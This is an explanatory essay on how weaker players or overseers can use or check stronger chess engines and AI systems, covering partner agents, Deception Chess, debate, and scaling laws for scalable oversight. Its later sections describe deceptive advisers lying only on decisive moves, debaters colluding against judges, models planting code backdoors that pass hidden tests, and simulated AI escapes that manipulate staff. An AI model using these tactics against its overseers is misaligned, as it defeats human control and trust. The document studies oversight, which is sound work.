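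In the first format, stochastic tag team, a fair coin flip before each move determines whether the strong or the weak partner makes it. The partners can't consult. The strong player has to leave positions that its partner can handle, since the partner may have to make the next move. Hamade and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand control to a person at any moment.

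The second format is a popular chess variant called hand and brain. The strong partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner, the hand, chooses a move with a piece of that type. When Maia is the hand, it picks a move at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the brain can't be certain what it will play. Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often makes choices he considers second-best because they suit his partner better.

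Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong partner:

- The **tree agent** is Maia with a search added. It explores future positions using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it expects everyone to play like Maia. It doesn't use a superhuman engine at all.
- The **expector agent** uses models of the other players to simulate what they will do next, and a strong engine to evaluate the resulting positions.
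- The **attuned agent** is Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia. It learns which positions tend to turn out well when a weak player makes some of the moves.

In tag team, the expector looks two moves ahead, one by the opponents and one by its own team. A coin decides who makes each of them, so there are four equally likely cases. If 1 stands for a strong player and 0 for a weak one, the cases are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The expector chooses

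best move = argmax_m ¼ · [w(m,00) + w(m,01) + w(m,10) + w(m,11)]

where w(m,s) is its team's chance of winning after move m and the two replies that the players in case s would make, and argmax picks the move with the highest total. To save computing time, the expector applies this rule only to its five most promising moves.

In hand and brain, it chooses a type of piece instead:

best piece = argmax_p Σ_m D_p(m) · w(m)

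Here D_p(m) is the probability that the hand plays move m when told to move piece p. Suppose a knight has one brilliant move with an 80% chance of winning, but the hand would find it only 30% of the time and would otherwise play knight moves with a 40% chance of winning. Naming the knight gives an average winning chance of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40, or 52%. If every likely rook move gives 60%, the expector names the rook. Leela would name the knight, because it names the piece that makes its own best move.

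### Better partners, weaker players

The table shows how each agent's team did against a team of Leela and Maia, and how each agent did alone against Leela. Win share counts a draw as half a win. The last column uses the agents' versions built for tag team.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
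| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia (for comparison) | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

Every result for the three agents in the team formats has a standard error of half a percentage point, so chance can't explain their wins. Under the Elo formula, a score of 66.5% corresponds to an advantage of about 120 rating points. When the expector and Leela play without partners, the expector scores 14%, which corresponds to a disadvantage of about 315 points.

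A good partner has to play well and predict what the weaker player will do. Being similar to the weaker player is not enough. Teams with Maia in both roles had the most similar partners possible, but they lost heavily.

A variant of the attuned agent shows the trade-off between playing strength and skill-compatibility more directly. The agent normally learns from both Leela's and Maia's moves. When Hamade and colleagues trained it only on Leela's, its score playing alone against Leela rose to 36.5%, but its team's score in tag team fell to 52%. They suspect that learning some of Maia's moves helped the original agent plan for them.

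The trade-off also appears in individual moves. In its tag-team games, the expector lost an average of 0.21 percentage points more win probability per move than Leela, but its Maia partner lost 0.84 points less per move than the Maia on Leela's team. Both Maias used the same network, so the difference between them came from the positions they had to play.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

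An agent can make that difference by helping its own weak partner avoid mistakes or by tricking the weak opponent into making more. Hamade and colleagues separated the two by changing what the expector planned for in tag team.

| What the expector planned for | Win share |
|---|---|
| Tricking only: the opponents' next move | 62.5% |
| Helping only: its own team's next move, assuming Leela replies for the opponents | 57.0% |
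| Both | 66.5% |

Both strategies work, but tricking opponents gives a larger advantage. The researchers suggest that tricking is easier because the opponents move next, while help for a partner must still work after the opponents reply. Someone working with an AI system usually has no weak opponent for it to trap, so the 57.0% result for helping is more relevant to them. It corresponds to an advantage of about 50 rating points, less than half of the full expector's.

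The results from hand and brain also depend heavily on the opponents. Hamade and colleagues compared each move Maia made as the hand with the move it would have chosen alone. Among their agents, only the expector chose pieces that improved Maia's moves, by about 0.3 percentage points on average. The tree agent, which won most often in this format, made them about 0.2 points worse. But when it steered Maia to its own preferred move, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after similar corrections by Leela. Much of the tree agent's success seems to have come from making the game difficult for the opponents.

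Win share therefore doesn't measure only how much a partner helps. A partner that can predict a weak player's mistakes can use that ability to prevent them or to cause them, which matters when an adviser may want the weaker player to lose. To measure help alone, an experimenter could replace the weak opponent with a strong one, or score only the weak partner's moves.

Agreeing with the weak partner is not enough either. The tree agent chose the same move as Maia 60% of the time, compared with 44% for Leela. The researchers also tested an extreme case, in which they removed the brain and let Maia choose all of its team's moves. That team scored only 40% against Leela's team because it had no strong partner to correct Maia.

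### When the partner is someone else

These agents had unusually good information. The expector could simulate the exact Maia network it was playing with and had models of both opponents. Hamade and colleagues tested what happens when the model of the weak player is wrong.

The researchers first swapped Maia 1100 and Maia 1900. All six agents designed for Maia 1900 (three in each format) still won when they played with Maia 1100, but only three of the six designed for Maia 1100 won with Maia 1900. The researchers think the agents designed for Maia 1100 took more risks to set traps, which backfired when a 1900-rated player saw through them. This suggests that if a partner's strength is uncertain, it is safer to guess too high. But the weak players on both teams changed together, so the result may have more to do with misjudging opponents than partners.

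The next test used models of 23 individual Lichess players, rated between 1400 and 1900. The expector relied on the general Maia network closest to each player's rating. Its median score in tag team was 53.3%, and it did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23 players. A general model can therefore be enough for the expector to outperform Leela, but most of its advantage is gone. In a smaller test with models of two players, giving the expector the right individual model raised its score from 57% to 68% for one and from 53% to 66.5% for the other.

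The expector designed for Maia failed most clearly with a weak partner that wasn't based on human play. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish until it was about as strong as Maia 1100, then used it as the weak player on both teams. The Maia expector scored 44%. One designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55% with it, but only 43.5% with Maia. The two weak players had similar strength but made different mistakes, so a strong player can't work out how to be a good partner from the weaker player's rating alone.

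The 23 players in these games were all networks that imitated people, and even the best of these networks fail to predict a large share of a person's moves. Human partners also get tired, learn during a game and form opinions about whoever they are playing with.

### Tests with people

The closest later test with people is from Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. They studied an assistant that makes one move for a player, who then plays the rest of the game. Stockfish would choose the move that is best if both sides continue well. Their method chooses the move with the highest expected result if people at the player's rating continue:

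best move = argmax_a V_H(position after a)

V_H estimates the final score using a network trained on 256 million positions from Lichess games by players rated between 400 and 2800. When the researchers simulated a single move chosen using V_H at random points in games, it beat Stockfish's choice by more than two percentage points for players rated 800, but only about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Strong players are more likely to find the follow-up moves that make Stockfish's choice work.

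Detecting such small differences with people would have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers picked 100 positions where simulations predicted that their method's move would beat both Stockfish's move and a typical human move by at least 20 points. They recruited 20 players rated between 800 and 2400 from local chess clubs. Each played 30 games, with ten starting just after a move from each of the three sources.

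Below a rating of 2000, players won significantly more often after the moves chosen for human follow-up than after Stockfish's moves or ordinary human moves. At the lowest ratings, the advantage over Stockfish's moves was more than 35 points. Above 2000, there was no difference between the chosen moves and Stockfish's, although the simulations had predicted one. The model may have underestimated how well strong players can follow up an engine's move.

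Because of how the positions were chosen, these results show that such differences exist, not how large they are in ordinary games. It is also hard to tell whether the moves helped the players or trapped their opponent. V_H assumes that both players are human, so a move may get a high value because it sets a problem for the opponent. The opponent in the experiment was a program from the same research, trained to imitate people at a similar rating, and it could have fallen for such traps. Repeating the games against Stockfish at a handicap would help show how much the moves made the game easier for the players themselves.

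The players also couldn't refuse the assistant's move, whereas real users can, and may prefer to make more of the decisions themselves. Results for a single move also may not hold when the assistant intervenes often, because the rest of the game then no longer looks like human play and Stockfish's choices become better. In simulations for players rated 800, the human-centred method stayed ahead until the assistant made about half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it fell behind above about 5%.

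*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied people's attitudes to a partner. Twenty-one club players, rated from 400 to 2200, played hand and brain with Maia at a fixed level of 1500. On every turn, the players could choose whether to name the piece or make the move. Against computer opponents near the players' own ratings, the pairs won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. No one played comparable games alone, so it isn't clear that Maia helped. Maia was also weaker than some of its partners.

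On average, the players rated their trust in Maia at 3 out of 6. In interviews, several said that one or two strange moves had changed how they used it. One lost a knight early on and then took over naming the pieces, to limit the damage Maia could do. Two suspected that Maia was playing badly on purpose, although it was only predicting human moves. Others took a puzzling choice as a sign of deeper reasoning. The name of a piece reveals little about the plan behind it, so players had to guess the rest.

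Before playing, 14 of the 21 said they would prefer to be the hand if their partner was more than 100 points stronger. Hamade and colleagues used this arrangement, but none of their three agents has been tested in it with people. A partner that deliberately avoids the best moves might also lose the trust of anyone who notices. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans (2025)* identifies the opposite risk, that engines often recommend sequences of moves most players can't follow.

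### What a few strong moves are worth

A strong partner may be able to help only occasionally. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured the value of such help to study cheating. Both players were the Stockfish engine set to a rating of 1500, and Stockfish at its maximum setting of 3190 could make a limited number of moves for White. Each average in the table comes from a million games, and White scored 0.515 without help.

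| Assisted moves allowed | Random timing | Large immediate gain | Gain compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |

Timing matters more than the number of moves. One well-timed move raised the score more than five at random moments, which raised it only to 0.585. Most moves in a game make little difference, and the weak player would have done fine on many of them anyway.

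In the third column, the helper steps in when its move would improve White's expected score by more than a set amount. For a single assisted move, the best threshold was about 0.2. The rule in the last column also considers what the helper would give up by acting now:

intervene if U ≥ V + θ

U is the expected gain in the final result from helping on this move, V is the expected gain from saving the help for the best later opportunity, and θ is a small adjustment found by trial and error. When help is allowed on one move, the resulting score is 0.705, which is what a player about 150 rating points stronger would expect.

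For people, the benefit would probably be smaller. Keren found that human players score about 0.08 less than engines do from equally good positions, because they make more mistakes when converting an advantage. Subtracting this from 0.705 gives a rough guess of 0.625. A weakened Stockfish makes different mistakes from a human, and the helper always chose moves by engine standards. Narayanan and colleagues' results suggest that the helper could do better with weaker players by choosing moves that are easier to follow up.

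The number of assisted moves also understates the work involved, because Keren's helper had a limit on how often it could step in but analysed every position in the game to decide when to do so. If a supervisor lacks expert time, someone or something else has to notice the critical moments first. The weak player often can't, because a blunder usually looks reasonable to the person making it. A network that predicts blunders could help, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues' best one would give many false alarms in ordinary games.

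## Can a weaker player use advice from a stronger one that may be lying?

A weaker player can sometimes use such advice, but the direct evidence from chess is two informal games, only one of which the weaker player won, and one online test. Narayanan and colleagues found that advice from a partner who is known to be helpful can improve a weak player's results. But a supervisor of a powerful AI system may not know whether the system's advice is meant to help.

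### Training some advisers to help and others to harm

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed creating this situation deliberately. An oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. In the chess version, a player gets one adviser for the whole game, whose advice is aimed at making the player either win or lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind of adviser but not which kind they have. Both kinds play far better than the player and the opponent. Hostile advisers are common enough that a player who always followed the advice would do worse than one who always ignored it, so the advice helps only a player who can tell some of the good advice from the bad.

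Miller and colleagues would create the advisers with the method behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They would train four AI players: the advised player, a friendly adviser, a hostile adviser and the opponent. The advisers would be stronger because they had more computing power. Before each move, the adviser would send a single move, several moves, or moves with reasons. The advised player would first commit to a move, and could then only keep it or switch to one the adviser had suggested, which would show whether the advice had any effect.

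The opponent would train separately so it could not learn to exploit the advice. It should also be as strong as the advised player is without help, which makes any benefit from the adviser easier to see. Miller and colleagues expect that training with advisers would change how well the advised player plays alone, so the experimenter would have to measure both players' strength again and adjust their computing power.

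The main result would be the probability of a friendly adviser below which the player ignores all advice. A cutoff of 40% would be worse news for the use of oracles than a cutoff of 20%. Miller and colleagues also wanted to know how the cutoff changes with the skill gap, the length of the messages and the chance to ask questions, and whether friendly advisers would learn to suggest only moves the player can understand.

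The position matters too. Suppose the player can't judge the advice at all and expects a score of O without it, H with a friendly adviser and L with a hostile one. Obeying is better if the probability p that the adviser is friendly satisfies

p > (O − L) / (H − L)

In a level position, O might be 0.5, H 0.8 and L 0.1, so p would have to exceed 0.57. In a nearly lost position, with O at 0.05, H at 0.25 and L at 0, p only has to exceed 0.2. A player who is losing badly should therefore follow the advice even if the adviser is probably hostile, and doing so doesn't show how well the player can judge advice. To avoid such cases, Miller and colleagues suggest tracking the player's estimated chance of winning, or using a version of Go in which the player tries to maximize the final score and so always has something to lose.

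A hostile adviser has to find moves that look good to a person but fail a few moves later, because the player would stop listening if it simply recommended the worst move. It could build trust with good advice first, but this might give the player a position that is easy to win without help. A friendly adviser may have to recommend moves that look strong as well as being strong, because the best move sometimes looks strange and a hostile adviser can say anything that a friendly one can.

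Nobody appears to have trained these four players, but people have tried out the roles themselves.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested testing whether people play better chess with advice from three experts, two of whom are lying. Zane, a user of the online forum LessWrong, organized the games. The opponent was supposed to be strong enough to beat the advised player reliably, but weak enough to lose to any of the advisers. The advisers discussed each move with the player in a group chat. They couldn't use chess engines, because they were meant to defend their own reasoning.

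| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advised player | Alex, roughly 800–900 on the US scale | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 on the US scale | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, officially 1600 on Chess.com | Komodo 10, officially 1400 on Chess.com |
| Time | 3 hours in total, about 2.5 used | 3 hours in total, just over 2 used |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

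Zane's account of the first game, *Deception Chess* (2023), estimates that Komodo 12 played at only 1200 to 1300 on the US scale. If so, it was around 400 points stronger than Alex, whose expected score without help was about 0.09. Alex's win is encouraging, but all of these ratings are guesses, and Komodo gave away material for no reason.

Alex won without working out who was honest. He gave a 70% chance that it was Aphyer, who was one of the two liars, when it was Zane. Aphyer had planned to give mostly good advice and betray Alex later, but Komodo's position collapsed first, which is the risk that Miller and colleagues had described. At move 21, Zane recommended a queen move, Aphyer made up a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex chose a safer move. An engine later showed that the queen could in fact have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had steered Alex away from a danger. Near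 the end, Zane suggested a pawn advance that he thought won easily, but everyone found it suspicious because it involved a sacrifice.

Alex focused on judging the moves rather than testing the advisers. He treated agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good, and he avoided risky positions even when most of the advisers recommended them. He said he could recognize good moves that he would not have found himself. This supports the idea that judging a plan is easier than making one, at least when the gap in skill is modest and the lying advisers are careful.

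In the second game, one of the liars, Blake, told Max to capture a rook on move 22. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted this was a terrible blunder, but Max was short of time and took the rook. He was checkmated twelve moves later. Afterwards Max was sure that Blake had been lying, and once he learned that there were two liars, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence. Max lost even though he identified both liars, while the other player won after misidentifying the honest adviser. Spotting a liar and choosing a good move are separate skills, and an experiment should score both.

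Zane never organized a third game. One win in two games gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the success rate. The players, the advisers and the skill gap all changed between the games, and there were no games without advice for comparison. An experimenter would need about 60 games with advice and 60 without to detect an improvement from winning 10% of games to winning 30%. Each game would take two or more hours, and each advised game would involve four people, which is a lot of work for volunteers.

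Chris Land, a chess master who offered to take part, pointed out that against a strong opponent almost any human advice will look deceptive, because even honest advisers make mistakes. He also described a simple way to deceive. When he shows students a position and asks which of three moves is best, they compare the three and miss a fourth that gives immediate checkmate. A deceptive adviser could likewise recommend a weak move by truthfully comparing it with even weaker ones.

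### How much should the advised player know?

Max sometimes misread chess notation and made moves that nobody had recommended. Zane saw this as a flaw in the experiment, but a commenter on LessWrong argued that it was part of what the experiment should measure. People who get advice from AI systems on technical problems will also misunderstand basic things, and good advisers need to notice and correct this. It would be useful to know if honest advisers can't explain the notation because the player no longer trusts anyone.

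Another commenter replied that someone who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if all three advisers were honest, and compared this to giving a hard programming task to someone who has never written code. Zane agreed, and added that people who ask an AI system for help may not know how to reach their goal but usually know what it is.

Both sides have a point, and a control group with only honest advisers could separate the effect of lying from the difficulty of communication. Suppose beginners win 10% of games alone, 60% with three honest advisers, and 20% when two of the three are lying. The liars would have removed most of the benefit of advice. If beginners won only 12% with three honest advisers, the main obstacle would be communication, and adding liars could make little difference. Running the same comparison at several ratings would show how much basic skill a player needs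 before dishonesty becomes the main obstacle.

### What a single move reveals

Another LessWrong commenter asked how well a player could tell a strong adviser from a weaker one even if neither was lying. Chess ratings run from roughly 800 to 3500, and a gap of 300 points is usually enough to tell from results which of two players is stronger, so chess has about nine or ten distinguishable levels of skill. But those levels are distinguished by the results of whole games, and a player who receives advice has to judge one move at a time.

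Suppose a game consists of 30 small contests, one per move, and the better player has the same slight advantage in each. Over n moves, the total advantage grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √n. The advantage therefore stands out √n times as clearly over n moves as it does in one. For 30 moves, √30 is about 5.5, so a single move has a depth of

10 / √30 ≈ 1.8 levels

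By the same reasoning, a 300-point gap over a whole game shrinks to about 55 points on a single move. Under the Elo formula, the stronger adviser has an expected score of 0.85 over a game but only 0.58 on one move. Even a perfect judge of moves would often prefer the weaker adviser's suggestion, and the player asking for advice is far from a perfect judge. The commenter concluded that it would be very hard to use one recommendation to tell any two engines apart.

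The exception is a game in which most moves hardly matter and a rare one decides the result. Both advisers would suggest something reasonable on an ordinary move, so the player couldn't tell them apart until the decisive move, when the difference could be almost as clear as over a whole game. Real chess seems closer to this case. In Keren's simulations, one well-timed strong move was worth more than five strong moves played at random moments.

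Because one move can decide a game, a hostile adviser can be honest on 29 moves and lie on the thirtieth. The player can therefore infer almost nothing from its earlier advice about whether to trust it on the move that matters. But a player who could recognize decisive positions would know when to be careful.

The commenter also outlined an experiment in which neither adviser lies. A player would first play a series of games with each engine's help, to measure how much each one improves the player's rating. The player would then get advice from both engines without knowing which was which. In one version, the player would see only the engines' preferred moves and scores. In others, the player could also look at the lines behind the moves or even play the engines against each other. If the player could tell the engines apart, the resulting rating should be close to the rating with the better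 engine alone. If the player were guessing, the result should be about halfway between the two ratings if every move matters equally, but closer to the rating with the worse engine if a single blunder decides the game.

A useful experiment would test whether a player finds it easier to tell apart engines rated 1800 and 2100 or engines rated 2700 and 3300. Players may also favour the weaker adviser because it agrees with them more often. The commenter had no plans to run the experiment, and nobody else seems to have done so.

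### Letting the advisers play it out

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a more structured way to use advisers who can't be trusted. Two AI systems each give an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

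"AI safety via debate" uses Go as its main illustration. If AlphaZero recommends a move, a novice has no way to tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a reply, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the game ends. The novice then only has to check that both sides followed the rules and count the score. This is a thought experiment, and the paper's only formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. In that experiment, debate raised a judge's accuracy from 59% to 89% when the judge saw six pixels.

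One line of play can stand in for many because each side chooses its own moves. Suppose the first debater claims that move x wins within three moves. For some reply z to every defence y, the judge J must then accept the final position as a win:

∃x ∀y ∃z : J(x, y, z) = win

With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 30³, or 27,000, lines to check, but the judge of a debate sees only one. The first debater has a winning answer to any defence if the claim is true, but if it is false, the opponent can choose a defence that has no winning answer. In theory, two perfect debaters could settle a very large class of problems this way (PSPACE, those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory), including who wins a game of Go of limited length. A judge who only checks a proposed solution can settle what is believed to be a much smaller class.

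Real debaters make mistakes, so a single line is weaker evidence. Suppose one side is a pawn ahead, and two players rated about 2300 disagree about which side is better. If they settled it with one game, then going by the Lichess curve, the player who was wrong would win about 41% of the time. Stronger debaters or repeated games would help. The debaters also need to be about equally strong. Irving and colleagues note that otherwise the stronger one may be able to tell lies that the weaker one can't refute.

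### Where a weak judge gets stuck

A novice can judge a finished game of Go or a checkmate, but a debate that stops earlier leaves an unfinished position, which the novice lacks the skill to evaluate. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate has not worked. Even a finished game shows only who won, and an amateur usually can't tell which moves were mistakes, so the result gives little help in judging the next recommendation.

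The rules of Deception Chess barred the advisers from playing each other in front of the player they advised. Zane wanted the games to resemble real decisions, where people can't try out a plan several times before they choose. The advisers had to argue in words, and in the second game Max couldn't follow lines longer than a move or two, so the advisers relied on general principles, which the liars could cite as easily as Conor.

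There appears to be no controlled test of debate with weak judges in chess or Go, but Richard Willis's *AI debate* (2023) is an informal one. Willis posted two positions on LessWrong and wrote the arguments of an honest and a deceptive AI adviser. He intended the test for players rated below about 1700 on Chess.com.

In the first position, readers saw a finished debate about whether Black should exchange queens. Three readers, who reported ratings of about 1450 and 1900 on Chess.com and 2100 on the US scale, all chose the exchange, which was the weaker move. The 1450-rated player at first agreed with the honest adviser but became suspicious because the adviser's main line was too long to check. Another reader guessed the right move partly because it looked like something an engine would play. Willis admitted that the two moves were too close in strength to make a good test.

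In the second position, readers could question both advisers. Stockfish scored the honest adviser's move at +2 pawns and the deceptive adviser's at −2. After asking several questions, the same 1450-rated player chose the deceptive adviser's move with 75% confidence. On the Lichess curve, this lowered the winning chance from 68% to 32%. The player had also asked, as a bluff, about two other moves, either of which would have kept the game level.

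The deceptive adviser had shown a line in which White came out ahead in material. The player accepted this as proof and never asked the honest adviser about it. Even after seeing the engine's verdict and looking six moves ahead, the player couldn't see why Black was winning. Each adviser also wrote the moves for both sides, unlike in the debate format that Irving and colleagues proposed. In a debate played out move by move, the honest adviser would have chosen Black's replies and could have steered away from that line. Willis wrote all the arguments himself, so the result also depends on how persuasive he was as each adviser.

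Tests outside chess suggest when debate helps a weaker judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate had mixed results when the judge could see the same information as the debaters, as in chess, where everyone sees the board. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that on coding and logic problems, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique worked about as well as several rounds of argument.

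In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, an experiment with questions about fictional worlds, however, judges who could check a few facts did worse on average than judges who could check none. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) raises the concern that a dishonest debater could make arguments too long and complex for the judge to tell from legitimate ones, much like the long lines in Willis's test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that the debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

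A LessWrong commenter suggested automating Deception Chess by giving language models access to engines of different strengths, so that thousands of games could be played. The engines would supply good moves, but the models might not be able to explain why the moves were good. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested language models' explanations of why an engine prefers one chess move to another, using an engine-based measure of how well the ideas in them generalize. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% when simply asked for an explanation and 29.6% with the paper's method. An honest adviser with such weak explanations could easily lose the argument to a liar, who can make up any reason that sounds convincing.

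## How does oversight change as the rating gap grows?

Oversight becomes less reliable as the rating gap grows, but how quickly depends on what the overseer has to judge. The most detailed estimates come from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, in which Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues at MIT studied four games between language models. They rated the overseers and the models being overseen much as chess federations rate players. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of successful oversight was about 52% in one game and between 9% and 14% in the other three. These figures are extrapolations, because no two models in the study were 400 points apart.

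### Two ratings for each model

Each game has a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. The models play both roles against one another, and each gets a Guard rating and a Houdini rating, chosen to make the Elo formula fit the results as closely as possible.

Engels and colleagues expect a model's rating at a game, E, to depend on its general ability, g, in three stages:

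- E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
- E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

The Guard and the Houdini each have their own curve relating general ability to rating, with four parameters, g₁, g₂, E₁ and E₂. Below g₁, a model isn't able enough to play the game at all, and its rating stays on a lower plateau at E₁. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α = (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁) points to the rating. Above g₂, the rating stays on an upper plateau at E₂ because more ability no longer improves results. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however intelligent they are.

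The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The 14 models they tested between February and April 2025 had ratings from 1103, for a small Llama model, to 1377, for a version of ChatGPT-4o. Under the Elo formula, voters should prefer the top model's answer to the bottom model's about 83% of the time.

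A group of models may fall entirely on one part of the curve. The researchers therefore compared a straight line, a curve with only the lower plateau, one with only the upper plateau, and the full curve. They kept the one with the lowest value of

AIC = 2(k − ln L)

where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the observed results under that curve. An extra parameter has to raise ln L by more than 1 to be worth including. This picks the best of the four candidates, but even the best may fit poorly.

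### A check on a solved game

The researchers first tested the curve on Counting to 21, a version of the mathematical game Nim. Players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another.

All three stages appeared in the ratings, which were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy. Strong models had higher ratings when they went first, as expected. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve, which the researchers attribute partly to Chatbot Arena measuring voters' preferences as well as intelligence.

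This check shows that the curve can describe a real game, but Counting to 21 has a perfect strategy that fits in a few lines of code. Few oversight tasks are likely to have an upper plateau so easy to reach.

### What the Guard has to judge

The four oversight games ask for different kinds of judgement.

| Game | What the Guard judges | Guard's rating as ability rises | Houdini's rating as ability rises |
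|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Which member of a group is secretly working against it | Rises | Rises more slowly |
| Debate | Which of two opposing answers is correct | Rises | Stays flat |
| Backdoor Code | Whether a program contains a hidden fault | Rises | Rises faster |
| Wargames | Which precautions will keep an AI system from escaping | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

The fits varied in quality. In Mafia, both ratings rose in roughly a straight line. In Wargames, the researchers' post about *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* says the Houdinis' ratings also rose slightly, but the fit was much cleaner for the Guards. The Debate result in the table comes from questions about common misconceptions. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth both ratings were mostly flat. Each set had only 20 questions.

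The flat line for debaters is little evidence of how a weak judge would fare against a strong liar who had no equally strong opponent. A debate has a Houdini on each side, so greater skill can help the honest side as much as the dishonest one. A reader of the post asked whether the judge's own resistance to deception then limits debate. In this framework it does, because only the judge's ability affects the result.

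In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working Python program. The new version must still pass the original tests, which the Houdini can't see, but give a wrong answer on an input the Houdini chooses. The Guard then examines the code five times and decides by majority vote. The researchers used 225 programs and gave the Houdini up to five attempts at each.

Stronger Houdinis won more often because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. The Guard was equally likely to catch a working backdoor whether a strong or a weak model had written it, so the Houdini's curve measures programming skill more than deception. The rules also favour suspicious Guards, because a Guard that flagged every program would never lose, even though a real reviewer who did that would be useless.

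In Wargames, a Guard and a Houdini at a fictional AI company each submit five actions a month for five months. The game has no answer key, so a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides whether the AI escaped. The stories are repetitive, and about 12% of the transcripts include a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, whom the AI tries to manipulate. Engels and colleagues warn that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out. Wargames has the story closest to the real danger of the four games, but its results are the hardest to trust.

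### Many small steps or one large one

If a Guard can't oversee a much stronger model, it might oversee a slightly stronger one. That model, once trusted, could oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It is the same idea as bootstrapping with training labels, except that the Guard has to win a contest at each step.

Suppose the first Guard and the final Houdini are D points apart in general ability, and n equal steps cover the distance. In the simplest case, each extra point of general ability adds one point to both the Guard's rating and the Houdini's. Let A be the number of points by which a Guard's rating exceeds the rating of a Houdini with the same general ability. With its terms rearranged, the paper's formula for the chance of winning every step is

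P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

A larger n makes each step easier because D/n shrinks, but each added step is another chance to fail. The formula gives these results for a gap of 400 points.

| Steps | No Guard advantage (A = 0) | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |
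| 8 | 0.1% | 36.7% | 89.9% |

With a 400-point advantage, the Guard wins a single large step half the time. If there are two steps, it wins each 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With more than two steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of making each step smaller.

If the task gives the Guard no advantage, adding intermediate models only makes oversight worse. Even when the steps are very small, a Guard facing a Houdini of nearly equal ability wins only about half the time, so a long series of steps almost always includes a loss. Nested oversight therefore needs a task that is easier for the Guard than for the Houdini. As this advantage becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the rating gap. This is one step for every 174 points, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points.

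Engels and colleagues also report that nested oversight becomes easier as the Houdini's lead in general ability grows, if its lead in the game itself stays fixed. They call this result counterintuitive. For example, suppose the final Houdini is rated 400 points above the first Guard at the game. If its general ability is also 400 points higher, A is 0 and the best success rate is 9%. If its general ability is 1,200 points higher, A is 800 and oversight in seven steps succeeds 83% of the time. In the second case, a 1,200-point lead in general ability would also make a model a far better Guard, so the intermediate models are very good overseers.

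The slopes are usually unequal. When the Houdini's rating rises faster than the Guard's, as in Backdoor Code, the Guard's advantage shrinks with every step up. Backdoor Code was the only one of the four games where a wider gap did not require more steps.

### The success rates at 400 points

Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps for each game, oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further for stronger target systems and approach zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. For comparison, the paper cites American safety standards that allow less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and less than one damaged core per 10,000 years for nuclear reactors.

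Wargames has the lowest oversight success rate, even though stronger Houdinis were hardly better at it than weaker ones. The rate is low because even weaker Houdinis escaped often.

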